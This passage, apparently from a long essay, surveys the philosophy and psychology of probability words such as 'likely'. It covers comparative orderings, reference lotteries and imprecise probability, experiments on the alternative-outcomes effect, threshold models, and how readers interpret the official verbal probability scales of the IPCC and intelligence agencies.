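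Suppes and Zanotti wrote that the measure is unique if there is *some* consistent way to compare the piles. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* corrects this with the example of a coin. If all we know is that heads is more likely than tails, there are many consistent ways to compare the piles, and the probability of heads can be anything between 1/2 and 1.

Cariani and colleagues note that if any measure matches an ordering, several measures generally match it. A listener who hears only comparisons should therefore expect to recover a range of probabilities.

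### The reference lottery

A reference lottery narrows the range by supplying the missing ties. Take an urn of 100 balls, some of them red, in which every ball is as likely to come out as every other. The tie among the balls gives each a probability of 1/100, so if 42 balls are red, the probability of drawing a red one is 0.42. We can then compare Abe's victory with draws from urns that contain different numbers of red balls:

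1. Choose an urn near the middle of the range that is still open, and ask the analyst whether Abe's victory or a red ball is more likely.
2. If the analyst chooses Abe, move to an urn with more red balls. If the analyst chooses the red ball, move to one with fewer. If the two are equally likely, stop, because the urn gives the probability exactly.
3. Repeat until only one ball separates the urns on either side.

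The analyst's earlier statements put the probability of Abe's victory between 1/3 and 1/2, so we might start with an urn of 100 balls, 42 of them red. Suppose the analyst thinks Abe's victory is more likely than drawing a red ball. The analyst then judges the red ball more likely when 46 balls are red, and again when 44 are, but judges Abe's victory more likely when 43 are. These four answers put Abe's probability between 0.43 and 0.44. Without the earlier statements, seven answers would always be enough to narrow the probability to an interval of 0.01 with an urn of 100 balls, and ten would be enough to narrow it to 0.001 with an urn of 1,000.

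The comparative-ordering view can interpret percentages by comparing events with draws from an urn, without requiring the analyst to state a number or know any probability theory. "Rain is 70% likely" is true if rain is exactly as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn in which 70 of the 100 balls are red. This also solves the problem of the bent coin that is three times as likely to land heads as tails, since heads is as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 75 red balls out of 100, and tails is as likely as drawing one from an urn with 25. But the ranking must now cover urn draws as well as the events people are talking about.

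We can also ask the analyst to choose between prizes. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (Neth 2023) builds on a proposal by the statistician Leonard Savage. Someone who would rather receive a prize if Abe wins than the same prize if a red ball comes out thinks Abe's victory is more likely than a red ball.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey's older method uses a price instead. If someone values $30 for certain exactly as much as a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and they value money in proportion to its amount, then their probability for rain is 0.3. This assumes that people maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Neth points out that people sometimes don't. Some people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, yet also prefer a 10%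 chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No way of valuing the money makes both choices maximise expected utility. Savage's test still works for such people, because every choice involves the same two results, getting the prize or not getting it.

It requires the prize to be equally valuable whichever event occurs, which is a problem if one of the events is a catastrophe that would leave nobody alive to collect the prize.

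### Events that cannot be compared with every urn

The reference lottery produces a number only if the analyst can compare the event with every urn. Keynes denied that this is always possible. In his 1921 example, someone is setting out for a walk when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Keynes thought that rain might be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely. If so, the procedure can fail at the first question, because comparing rain with an urn with 50 red balls means judging whether rain is more likely than not.

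Koopman's fair lotteries face the same difficulty, because the axioms do not guarantee that we can compare every hypothesis with every set of tickets. A hypothesis therefore has a lower number, set by the lotteries that are clearly less probable than it, and an upper number, set by those that are clearly more probable. It has a single numerical probability only if the two numbers are equal. George Boole had gone further in 1854, calling it "unphilosophical" to claim that the strength of an expectation, as an emotion, could be measured against "any numerical standard" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*).

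An analyst who hesitates over an urn may think the two events are equally likely or may be unable to compare them. Trying a few more urns should show which. If the analyst hesitates at 43 red balls but answers clearly at 42 and 44, the analyst probably considers the events equally likely at 43. If the hesitation lasts from 36 to 48, it is more accurate to report that range than a single number. An interviewer who insists on one number will probably get one, but it may reflect the interviewer's insistence more than the analyst's opinion.

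Neth's theorem allows many other options to be incomparable. Someone may be unable to rank a career as a doctor against one as a rock star, or to choose between two complicated investment portfolios, and still have a unique probability function. But a single probability function orders every pair of events, so the theorem cannot establish one for a person who has no answer to some of the questions about urns.

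### Reasoning with a range

If the answers leave a range, we can represent them by the set of all measures that fit them. This set is usually infinite, but a few of its measures are often enough to show that a claim doesn't follow from the answers. For example, the rows with 0.34 and 0.49 for Abe show that the analyst's statements don't settle whether Abe's probability is above 0.4. Harrison-Trainor and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for comparisons: if a set of measures makes a statement true, so does some subset whose size is at most proportional to the statement's length. The subset can be this small because one measure is enough to refute each comparison that the statement denies.

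*Logics of Imprecise Comparative Probability* (Ding, Holliday and Icard 2021) extends the logic to cover new information. Suppose Cal withdraws from the election, and the news favours neither Abe nor Bea. We update each measure in the set by dividing Abe's probability by the sum of Abe's and Bea's. Abe's new probability is above 1/2, because Abe was more likely to win than Bea. It is also below 2/3, and approaches that limit if Abe started near 1/2 and the others near 1/4. The analyst's three comparisons therefore put numerical bounds on Abe's chances in a situation the analyst never mentioned.

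Their logic also covers becoming aware of a new proposition. Introducing an urn can make an analyst aware of one, since an analyst who has never thought about the urn need not have an opinion on how it compares with Abe.

Comparisons of likelihood have a parallel in set theory. The axiom of choice guarantees that, of any two sets, one is at least as large as the other. Without it, two sets may not be comparable in size. *The Logic of Cardinality Comparison Without the Axiom of Choice* (2022) shows that, for sets that cannot be paired one-to-one with a proper part of themselves, comparisons of size obey the same logic as comparisons of likelihood based on sets of probability measures. This is partly because we can turn the probabilities into fractions and then into whole numbers, as in the proof about the new lifting, and whole numbers can count the members of sets.

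### Whether comparisons come first

Philosophers disagree about whether the analyst could have a definite degree of belief beyond what the comparisons convey. Comparativists hold that degrees of belief consist entirely of comparisons. Stefánsson (2016), in *What Is ‘Real’ in Probabilism?*, argues that comparative beliefs are psychologically real and numerical degrees are not. On this account, the rule that rational degrees of belief should obey the probability axioms is really a rule about comparisons. Neth is sympathetic to a similar view, that probability functions are devices for representing comparisons.

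One plank is five times as long as another if it is as long as five copies of the other laid end to end. Comparativists can explain in the same way why someone is five times as confident of one thing as of another, as long as there are enough equally likely, mutually exclusive propositions to serve as copies. Elliott, though a critic of comparativism, rejects the objection that comparisons cannot explain such ratios because squaring a person's probabilities changes the ratios but preserves all the comparisons. *Comparativism and the Measurement of Belief* points out that we could also measure planks on a scale where laying two end to end multiplies their numbers, and one plank would still be as long as five copies of another.

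Elliott's main objection concerns cases where the ordering does not fix the numbers. In a version of Elliott's example with our candidates, Sally thinks that Abe is as likely to win as to lose, and that Bea is more likely to win than Cal. She is offered a bet that wins $10 if Bea is elected and loses $20 if Cal is. If her probabilities for Bea and Cal are 0.4 and 0.1, the bet is worth $2 on average and she should accept. If they are 0.3 and 0.2, it loses $1 on average and she should refuse. Sally might accept the bet one day and refuse it the next without changing her mind about any comparison. The natural explanation is that her degrees of belief have changed, but a comparativist cannot give that explanation.

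A comparativist can reply that Sally probably has opinions about other things, such as urns. If her probability for Bea fell from 0.4 to 0.3, she would stop thinking that Bea is more likely to win than a red ball is to be drawn from an urn with 35 red balls out of 100, so her comparisons would change after all. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* objects that comparativists would have to show that everyone's comparisons are rich enough for this. The reply seems adequate for most real people, who know about dice and cards, but it is less convincing as an account of what belief is, because it makes Sally's exact confidence in Bea depend on her having opinions about things like urns.

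Another of Elliott's examples is harder to answer with urns. Sally has become so sceptical that she keeps a 1% doubt even about logical truths. She prefers a certain $90 to a gamble that pays $100 if it rains or doesn't rain and costs her $1,000 otherwise. This makes sense if all her degrees of belief, including those about urns, have been squeezed into the range from 0.01 to 0.99, since the gamble is then worth 0.99 × $100 − 0.01 × $1,000 = $89. But squeezing changes none of her comparisons, so a comparativist has to say that Sally believes what everyone else does about logical truths and is choosing badly.

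Comparisons between people raise the same issue. Two people may rank all outcomes in the same order of likelihood, though one seems much more confident than the other that the top-ranked outcome will happen. Stefánsson has argued that comparativism can explain such differences, but Elliott (2022), in *What Is ‘Real’ in Interpersonal Comparisons of Confidence*, argues that the explanation fails.

*The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* derives ratios partly from preferences. For someone who is indifferent between getting one unit of value if a bent coin lands heads and getting three units if it lands tails, heads is three times as likely as tails. This method needs no copies of tails. It treats confidence as real in its own right, but it assumes that people maximise expected utility, so it faces the difficulty that Neth raises for Ramsey.

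Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007) reject attempts to define degrees of belief in terms of preferences, and take degrees of belief as basic. They imagine a monk who has degrees of belief but no preferences, so offering him bets could not reveal his opinions.

The dispute affects what a listener can reasonably ask for. If comparativists are right, an analyst who has ranked the candidates but has no opinion about any urn has nothing more exact to report, and would have to form a new opinion to give a percentage. If Elliott is right, the analyst may already have a more exact degree of belief, which choices between bets could reveal.

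## How probable something must be to count as likely

People who agree on an outcome's probability can still disagree about whether it is likely. Suppose the Golden State Warriors have a 49% chance of winning the NBA basketball title, and no other team has more than a 3% chance. In a discussion of which teams might win, it seems fine to call the Warriors likely champions, even though there is a 51% chance that another team will win. Cariani and colleagues introduce this example for "confident" and then extend it to "likely". Yalcin had made a similar point about "likely" in 2010.

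Theorists have proposed three rules for the positive form "A is likely":

- **The one-half rule:** A is more likely than not-A. On the probability-scale view, this means P(A) > 1/2.
- **The shifting threshold:** P(A) > t, where the context sets t.
- **The alternatives rule:** A is more likely than each of its alternatives, the rival outcomes under discussion.

"The Warriors are likely to win" is false under the one-half rule and true under the alternatives rule. Under the shifting threshold, it is true if t is below 0.49, so this account makes no prediction about the case until we specify what determines t.

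Either of the main views can adopt any of these rules. The one-half rule and the alternatives rule use only comparisons, so they require only a ranking. A defender of the comparative-ordering view can also replace the number t with a benchmark proposition, so that rain is likely if it is more likely than drawing a red ball from a particular urn.

### What the alternatives rule gives up

If the only alternatives are rain and no rain, the alternatives rule gives the same results as the one-half rule. With more alternatives, the two rules can give different results. Suppose that tomorrow will bring rain, snow or sun, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Rain is more likely than either snow or sun, so by the alternatives rule rain is likely. But the probability of no rain is 0.6, so under this rule "rain is likely" doesn't entail "rain is more likely than no rain". Cariani and colleagues accept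 that this significantly weakens the logic of "likely", and they don't commit to the rule.

Yalcin's pattern V1, that A and not-A are not both likely, also fails. Rain counts as likely when compared with snow and sun separately. "No rain" also counts as likely, because its only alternative is rain, and it is more probable than rain, at 0.6 to 0.4. Yet "it's likely to rain and it's likely not to" sounds like a contradiction. A defender can reply that hearers keep one set of alternatives in mind for the whole sentence, and that no set contains both "no rain" and the separate outcomes "snow" and "sun".

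The rule also invalidates V11, under which anything at least as likely as a likely outcome is itself likely. In a variant of the basketball example, the Warriors, who play in the Western Conference, have a 35% chance of winning, no other team has more than 5%, and the Eastern Conference teams have 36% between them. Under the rule, the Warriors are likely to win because they are far ahead of every other team. An Eastern win is slightly more probable, but it is not likely, because the alternative is a Western win, at 64%. With a shifting threshold, this can't happen unless the threshold changes between the sentence about the Warriors and the sentence about the East.

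Ordinary speech only partly supports the alternatives rule. "The Warriors are likely to win, but it's more likely that they won't" sounds odd, although the rule makes it true if their chance of winning is 49%. Perhaps "they won't" adds a new alternative halfway through the sentence. That would explain the oddness without giving up the rule, but it would also make the rule harder to test.

### Raffles, cookies and classrooms

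Psychologists studied the influence of alternatives well before semanticists did. Windschitl and Wells (1998), in *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect*, begin with a raffle of ten tickets, three of them yours. In one version, seven other people hold one ticket each. In the other, one person holds all seven. Your chance of winning is 30% in both, but many people feel more optimistic in the first, where no rival has more tickets than they do.

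That raffle is only an illustration. The experiments used larger raffles and other situations, always keeping the probability of the main outcome the same while changing how the remaining probability was divided among the alternatives. In the first, participants imagined holding 21 of the 88 tickets at a charity evening, a 24% chance of winning. In the second, a girl reached into a jar without looking and took one of nine cookies, two of which were chocolate chip. In the third, a student called Randy cleaned 30 of a university's 50 rooms each week, and a teacher wanted to know who had cleaned a certain classroom.

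Some participants answered in words, on a scale from "impossible" to "certain" with "as likely as unlikely" in the middle, and others answered in percentages. Each group had 96 people for the raffle, 96 for the cookies and 74 for the classroom, and half of each group read each version. Windschitl and Wells scored the answers from 0 to 10 in the first two experiments and used 21-point scales in the third.

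| Main outcome | Alternatives spread out | Alternatives concentrated | Mean verbal answers | Mean numerical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You win (21 tickets) | 15, 14, 13, 13 and 12 tickets | 52, 6, 5, 2 and 2 tickets | 6.1 and 5.3 | 3.3 and 3.1 |
| Chocolate chip (2 cookies) | seven other kinds, one of each | 7 oatmeal | 4.2 and 3.1 | 2.5 and 2.4 |
| Randy cleaned it (30 rooms) | 7, 5, 5 and 3 rooms | 20 rooms | 13.9 and 11.9 | 12.3 and 11.7 |

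In all three experiments, people who answered in words gave significantly higher answers when the alternatives were spread out, while those who answered in percentages gave nearly the same answers either way. Concluding that alternatives affect words but not numbers requires comparing the two effects directly, and the difference between them was statistically significant only for the cookies.

The averages also pose a problem for the alternatives rule. When the other raffle tickets were spread out, you had more than anyone else, and the mean of 6.1 was close to "slightly likely". The one-half rule can't explain such a high rating for a 24% chance. But chocolate chip was also the most common kind of cookie when the other kinds were spread out, and there the mean of 4.2 was close to "slightly unlikely". If being more probable than every alternative were enough to make an outcome likely, both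 means should have been on the "likely" side of the scale. The raffle mean also didn't fall clearly on the "unlikely" side when one guest had more tickets than you, since it was still 5.3 when that guest held 52.

Windschitl and Wells warn against converting positions on the verbal scale into probabilities. The difficulty remains despite this warning, because the scale's labels contain the word "likely", and a theory of "likely" should specify when those labels apply.

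### The strongest rival and the hopeless ones

A person who leads a raffle by a wide margin feels better about it than one who leads narrowly. Windschitl and Young (2001), in *The Influence of Alternative Outcomes on Gut-Level Perceptions of Certainty*, asked 96 students to rate 20 raffles from "not good at all" to "very good" according to how they felt about their chances "at a gut level". In one set of raffles, the student always had 17 of 59 tickets, a 29% chance, and the other five players held:

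- 9, 9, 8, 8 and 8 tickets,
- 16, 7, 7, 6 and 6 tickets, or
- 32, 3, 3, 2 and 2 tickets.

Across five sets like this one, students felt best when the other tickets were evenly spread, worse when one rival was close behind them, and worst when a rival was ahead. In further experiments, the effect persisted but was smaller when the student had the fewest tickets, and it depended mainly on the rival with the most tickets.

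The student leads in the first two of these raffles, so the alternatives rule doesn't distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires representing the size of the lead, which is easy with a probability measure and harder with a bare ranking. In both versions of the classroom experiment, Randy is more likely to have cleaned the room than any combination of the other students, so comparing Randy with them can't explain why the answers differed. On a probability measure, Randy leads the closest rival by 46 percentage points in one version and 20 in the other. A defender of the comparative-ordering view would have to add outside standards of comparison, such as urns, or deny that the effect has anything to do with meaning.

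Adding alternatives that have almost no chance can make people rate an outcome as more likely. In 2004, Windschitl and Chambers, in *The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment*, gave 44 students ten questions about fictional surveys. One asked how likely it was that pizza had come top when children chose their favourite dinner. Some students were given only pizza and hamburger as options, while others were also given eggplant parmesan and grilled fish. Extra options can take votes from pizza but can hardly help it, yet students rated pizza's victory as more likely when the two weak options were on the list (9.96 against 9.43 on an 11-point scale). Over all ten questions, the average ratings were 9.37 with weak options and 8.55 without them, and nine of the ten questions showed the effect.

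Windschitl and Chambers offer two explanations. Pizza may look stronger because it easily beats more of the options on the list. Or people may average the strengths of the other options when they should add them, so two weak options lower the average.

The experiments isolate different features of the alternatives:

| Experiment | Number of alternatives | Strongest alternative | Rating of the main outcome |
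|---|---|---|---|
| 21 of 88 tickets | five in both versions | rises from 15 tickets to 52 | falls |
| 17 of 59 tickets | five in all versions | rises from 9 tickets to 16 to 32 | falls |
| Favourite dinner | rises from one to three | hamburger in both versions | rises |

A threshold that depended only on the number of alternatives would explain the result about dinners but not the raffles, while comparison with the most probable alternative would explain only the raffles. If both kinds of result reflect the meaning of "likely", the rule that fits them must be more complicated than any of the three proposed.

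### Feelings or meanings

Windschitl and Wells present their results as evidence of two ways of thinking, rather than as a discovery about the word "likely". One is slow reasoning that follows the rules of probability. The other is quick, associative thinking that compares the main outcome with individual rivals. Percentages prompt people to reason by the rules, while words leave more room for intuition. In one of their experiments, participants could find out how many tickets one other player held. Of the 137 who had a preference, 118 asked about the player with the most tickets.

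The best evidence for this explanation is that alternatives also affect choices. Windschitl and Wells offered 80 people a place in one of two raffles, each with 25 places and a $20 prize. In one raffle, someone called Kirk Way had taken seven places. This didn't change anyone else's chance of winning, but 65% of the participants chose the other raffle, and more than half of those gave reasons that mentioned or suggested a comparison with Kirk Way. Windschitl and Chambers also found that very implausible alternatives affected how much people said they would bet.

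A shifting threshold can't explain these choices by itself. When the threshold for "tall" changes, we don't think anyone has grown. If Kirk Way's tickets only changed which outcomes counted as "likely", nobody would have had a reason to avoid that raffle, so at least part of the effect must be on people's feeling of certainty.

Feelings of certainty can also vary when the alternatives stay the same. In an experiment that Windschitl and Wells describe, participants read that a doctor had given a traveller a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria. They expressed more certainty that the traveller would catch it if the trip was to India than if it was to Hawaii. In both cases the alternatives are catching malaria and not catching it, so neither the one-half rule nor the alternatives rule predicts a difference.

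But the probability-scale view can also explain why the verbal answers moved when the percentages did not. Dividing the other tickets differently doesn't change the degree given as a percentage, but it can change the thresholds for labels such as "fairly likely", which would produce the pattern in the table of raffles, cookies and classrooms. This explanation doesn't extend to the choice of raffle, or to Windschitl and Young's ratings, where people were asked how they felt and the answers did not include the word "likely".

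Feelings about an outcome don't always affect what people plan to do. Windschitl and Wells showed 152 people a forecast with a 27% chance that a hurricane would hit their town. The highest chance for any other stretch of coast was 17% on the first map and 70% on the second. People who saw the first map were more concerned (7.0 against 6.1 on a nine-point scale), but the average inclination to flee inland was 7.3 for both maps.

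A reasonable test is again whether speakers keep a judgment once they see clearly what it involves. Of the 28 people who chose Kirk Way's raffle, nine said that their chances were the same in both raffles, and Windschitl and Wells suspect that many of the nine were first drawn to the other raffle and then corrected themselves. The judgment about the Warriors seems more stable, since someone can know all the percentages, feel no confusion about them, and still call the Warriors likely champions. The feeling of certainty can account for most of the raffle results, but it explains this use of "likely" less well.

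### Thresholds that are useful to have

We learn more about a sentence's meaning by asking people whether it is true than by asking how they feel. *Talking about probability* reports an experiment in which 425 participants read about a game show. Two to five candidates earned balls with their names on them, and the host drew one of the 100 balls to choose the winner. Participants knew how many balls candidate A had, and the other candidates shared the rest equally or almost equally. Participants then judged whether "The winner is probably candidate A" was true.

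When A had 40 balls, more people accepted the sentence as the number of candidates rose. The one-half rule makes the sentence false in every case, because A's chance of winning is always 40%. This is the clearest evidence against a fixed threshold of one half for "probably". It doesn't show whether the number of rivals or the strength of the best one matters more, because both changed together, from one rival with 60 balls to four rivals with 15 each.

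The experiment tested a model that derives the threshold from what it would be useful for "probable" to mean. It works as follows:

1. A speaker has some degree of belief in A, one of n possible outcomes, and can either say that A is probable or say nothing.
2. If the speaker says nothing, the listener's expected degree of belief is 1/n.
3. If the speaker says that A is probable, the listener assumes that its probability is at least t, and considers every assignment of probabilities that satisfies this condition equally plausible. The listener's expected degree of belief is then t + (1 − t)/n.
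4. Communication succeeds fully if the listener ends up at least as confident of A as the speaker is. Otherwise, the loss is the square of the difference between their degrees of belief.
5. The best threshold is the value of t that makes communication most successful on average, over all the beliefs a speaker might have.

With three outcomes, for example, the best threshold is about 0.47, and hearing "A is probable" raises the listener's probability for A from 0.33 to about 0.65. If the threshold were much lower, the word would apply so often that the listener would learn little from it. Speakers with fairly strong beliefs would have to stay silent if it were much higher, leaving the listener at 0.33.

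| Number of outcomes | Best threshold | 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

The model therefore predicts a threshold above one half for a yes-or-no question and below one half when there are three or more outcomes. To compare it with the participants' answers, the researchers assumed that speakers only tend towards the best threshold and that individuals vary. The model's predictions correlated with the answers at 0.94, compared with 0.88 for a simpler rule that "probable" means having a probability above 1/n. The simpler rule is equivalent to the alternatives rule in this experiment, because the rivals were equally probable. A needed more than a lead over the other candidates before most people would call A the probable winner, which also fits the low ratings for chocolate chip.

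Some of the model's assumptions are artificial. For example, it assumes no harm is done when the listener becomes more confident than the speaker, which a doctor or weather forecaster would not accept. However, counting both kinds of error equally raises the best threshold for two outcomes only from 0.63 to 0.67. A more serious limitation is that the threshold depends only on the number of outcomes. The model therefore predicts no difference between the two versions of the 88-ticket raffle, because both had five rivals.

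The model adds to the probability-scale view a reason why the threshold moves in one direction and not another. It also makes meaning harder to separate from pragmatics (the study of how people use sentences to communicate), because the threshold is part of the word's meaning but speakers' goals determine its value. A defender of the comparative-ordering view could adopt the idea by using benchmark propositions as thresholds, but the model's calculations of gains and losses require numerical degrees of belief.

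### Likely amounts

When researchers ask people to translate "likely" into a number, the average answer is usually around 70%. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022) point out in *What is a “likely” amount?* that this research mostly concerns events that either happen or don't. Costs, temperatures and dates have many possible values, and how many we count depends on how finely we divide the scale. Teigen and colleagues ran six studies with 2,228 participants to find out which amounts people call likely.

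In the first study, 220 people read about the expected cost of a Norwegian road. Some saw a bell-shaped curve centred on £110 million and filled in the range that experts would call the "likely" cost or the "most likely" cost. If "likely" means a probability well above one half, a likely range has to be wide, whereas the most likely range can be narrow. But the average ranges were almost the same, £87 million to £132 million for "likely" and £91 million to £136 million for "most likely".

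This result alone doesn't show that people call improbable outcomes likely. In the original cost report, the middle 70% of the curve covered £70 million. On a bell curve with that spread, a range of £45 million around the middle has a probability of about one half, and participants had no figures for the spread. The later studies give stronger evidence because they used bar charts with the values marked. Participants called segments in the middle of the chart likely even when their probability was low, but not segments at the edges that were equally or more probable.

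Taken at face value, these answers violate V11, since people judge one outcome likely but not another that is at least as probable. Neither a single threshold on the probability scale nor a single benchmark in a ranking can produce that result. The alternatives rule can, if people compare a segment in the middle with others of its size but compare a large segment at the edge with everything else.

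Teigen and colleagues prefer to describe a likely amount as a representative one, which we should expect and prepare for more than other amounts. They add that a useful estimate has to be reasonably narrow. A road will very probably cost between nothing and £200 million, but that range is too wide to be informative. They conclude that "likely" implies a high probability only when there are two possible outcomes.

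That conclusion is less secure because they also found that participants overestimated the probability of the middle segments after calling them likely. Some participants may have applied the one-half rule correctly to a probability they had misread from the chart. The task may also have encouraged them to look for the most probable segment. In an earlier experiment, people called a C grade "probable" when 40 of 100 students had received one, but no grade had a probability above one half, so they may have chosen the most likely grade. This is close to the use of "likely" in the Warriors example, where the question is which team will win, and it matters for warnings that call one outcome of advanced AI the "most likely".

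### "Likely" and "probably"

Cariani and colleagues assume for simplicity that "likely" and "probable" are perfect synonyms, and *Talking about probability* mentions "subtle differences" but sets them aside.

The earlier example of two strong favourites in a race gave a reason to apply the one-half rule to "probably" and a lower threshold to "likely". But the game-show experiment used "probably", and people still became more willing to accept it at 40% as the number of candidates grew. Either the one-half rule is wrong for "probably" too, or those participants were instead judging whether A was the best guess.

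The same participants would need to judge both words in the same game to settle this. If they accepted "A is a likely winner" at 40% and rejected "A will probably win", that would support the division. It would also help to ask those who accepted "probably" whether A was more likely to win than to lose. Anyone who said no would be using "probably" without implying "more likely than not", an inference that Yalcin builds into the word, as do Holliday and Icard.

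## What numbers people attach to probability words

For more than fifty years, psychologists have asked people what percentage they have in mind when they read "likely" or "unlikely". The answers show how much a reader can learn from a verbal forecast, and how consistently people judge which of two things is more likely. They can't settle what the words mean, because a reader may infer a number that the word doesn't express.

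### Averages and spread

In a 1967 study by Lichtenstein and Newman, the mean answer for "likely" was 72%. In Beyth-Marom's 1982 study, the middle half of the answers ran from 55% to 85%. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines these studies with later ones and gets averages of 85% for "very likely", 72% for "quite likely", 59% for "somewhat likely" and 21% for "not likely". The pooling is rough because it treats the midpoint of a range as an average and converts answers on a seven-point scale into probabilities by assuming that the points are equally spaced.

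People seem to treat "not likely" as the opposite of "likely", leaving a range of probabilities between them that neither phrase covers. If "not likely" only denied that something was likely, it would also apply to a coin landing heads, and we might expect a higher average figure for it.

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Participants read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each sentence, they gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the report's authors meant. Afterwards, 809 participants gave numbers for the probability words in isolation.

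| | "Likely" | "Unlikely" |
|---|---|---|
| Mean best estimate, word in a sentence | 73% | 29% |
| Mean best estimate, word alone | 75% | 22% |
| Standard deviation, word in a sentence | 13.0 points | 20.7 points |

The standard deviation measures how far people's answers typically lie from the average. People disagreed much more about "unlikely" than about "likely", even though the averages are about equally far from 50%. Wintle and colleagues suggest that "likely" directs attention to reasons the outcome would happen, whereas "unlikely" directs it to the outcome not happening, without specifying what would happen instead.

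These averages vary between studies. When the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested sentences from climate reports, the mean was 54% for "likely" and 44% for "unlikely". The two words were only ten points apart, compared with 44 points in Wintle and colleagues' sentences. Differences in subject matter and in how the experimenters presented the official ranges may explain some of the difference between the studies. "Around 70%" is therefore a fair summary of how people read "likely" in many studies, but it doesn't reliably predict how they will read it in a particular report.

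An average can also be a number that hardly anyone has in mind. In Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis of 20 studies, the mean for "possible" is about 37%, but the answers cluster near zero and near 50%. Some people apparently take "possible" to mean only that the outcome isn't ruled out, and others that it has a serious chance.

The evidence is less clear on whether each person uses a probability word consistently than on whether people agree with one another. Several reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* suggest that individuals use a word in much the same way each time, so one person might always take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%. Other studies have found that one person's interpretation changes with the context, including how common the event usually is. Both findings could be true if each person has a stable meaning for a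 word on its own and adjusts it to the subject. If so, a speaker's general definition of "likely" is not a reliable guide to what they meant by it in a particular warning.

Two phrases can also differ in ways that no percentage captures. Teigen (2025) recalls asking people about two forecasters. Forecaster A said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20, and B said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of one group thought B had the higher probability in mind. Another group learned that the price did reach $20, and two-thirds of them thought A had been more right. "Possible" draws attention to the chance that the event will happen, while "not quite certain" draws attention to the chance that it won't. This difference also affected decisions in an experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe. Almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment when there was "some possibility"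 it would be effective as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", though a separate group had given the two phrases the same probability.

### Official tables

Collins, in *Words of estimative probability*, quotes an account of a 1951 American intelligence estimate that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to run the office that published the estimate, took this to mean about 65%, but when he asked the members of the board responsible for such estimates, they gave figures from 20% to 80%. Kent later proposed a table in which "probable", with "likely" as a synonym, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points.

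Several organisations now publish tables that match probability words to numbers. The US standard is Intelligence Community Directive 203, and British intelligence assessors use a "probability yardstick". *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* sets out the scales of NATO, the European Food Safety Authority and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

| Table | Range for "likely" |
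|---|---|
| Kent's proposal | about 63–87% |
| US intelligence standard | 55–80% |
| UK yardstick | 55–75% |
| NATO | 60–90% |
| European Food Safety Authority | 66–90% |
| IPCC | 66–100% |

An outcome with a 58% probability counts as "likely" in the American and British tables but not in the other four. An outcome with a 95% probability counts as "likely" only in the IPCC's table.

The IPCC's range for "likely" extends up to certainty because its categories overlap. "Very likely" means more than 90%, and anything very likely is also likely. The threshold rule works the same way. The American ranges don't overlap, so an analyst who writes "likely" implies that the probability is not 95%. Those ranges are closer to what hearers usually infer from the word. Wintle and colleagues point out that the IPCC's system isn't intuitive and readers may wonder whether "likely" stops where "very likely"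 begins.

The IPCC publishes a table of the numerical probabilities its words stand for, but readers don't always use it. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues studied 25 samples of people in 24 countries, using 17 languages, and found that participants read the words as closer to 50% than the panel intended. According to Fordham University, most participants took "very likely" in a sentence about heatwaves to mean around 70%. *Lost in translation?* compared British and Chinese readers and found that Chinese readers' interpretations were further from the IPCC's table and varied more.

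Budescu and colleagues also tested different ways of presenting the table. In one experiment, some participants could click on a link to it and others saw the range in brackets after each word. Those with the link opened it only one time in eight. Participants' numbers were consistent with the guidelines 27% of the time with the link and 40% with the brackets. In another experiment, which included a group with no table, the rates were 21% without a table, 19% with a link and 30% with brackets, so the link did not improve consistency.

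Wintle and colleagues repeated the comparison with the American table and added a version in which the range appeared when readers moved the mouse over the word. They measured how much each participant's range overlapped with the official one. If someone thinks "likely" means 60–90%, for example, that range shares 20 points with the official 55–80%, and the two together span 35 points, so the overlap is 20/35, or 57%.

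| Presentation | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| No table | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on moving the mouse | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half the people given a link to the table opened it. Those who did still averaged only 44% overlap, so failing to consult the table was only part of the problem. Even when the range appeared right next to the word, about one in five best estimates fell outside it. Some readers evidently keep their own sense of a word after seeing an official definition, or doubt that the author followed it.

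Budescu (2016) proposed to the IPCC that authors be free to narrow a probability word's numerical range when the evidence allows. If "likely" normally meant 60–85%, they could write "likely (65%–75%)". In that format the numbers give most of the information, and the word mainly helps readers who prefer words.

### Worse outcomes and higher numbers

People tend to read a probability word as a higher number when the outcome is worse. This is hard to show by comparing different events, because terrible events are usually rarer than mild ones, and how common an event is also affects how people read the words. Harris and Corner (2011) therefore kept the event the same and changed its consequences. They described a rise in sea level as "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". In one version the rise would make an island disappear, and in the other high cliffs protected the island. People gave the rise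 a higher probability in the first version, although the cliffs do not affect whether the sea rises.

One explanation is that underestimating a disaster usually does more harm than overestimating it, so people tend to estimate high. Speakers have the same reason to exaggerate, since others may fail to prepare if the danger is understated. Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues tested this in *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (2024) with 363 weather professionals and trainees in Southeast Asia. They gave participants the numerical probability of an impact, such as flood damage, and asked them to place a warning on a grid with severity on one axis and likelihood, from "very low" to "high", on the other. Participants could therefore report that an impact was severe without raising its likelihood rating.

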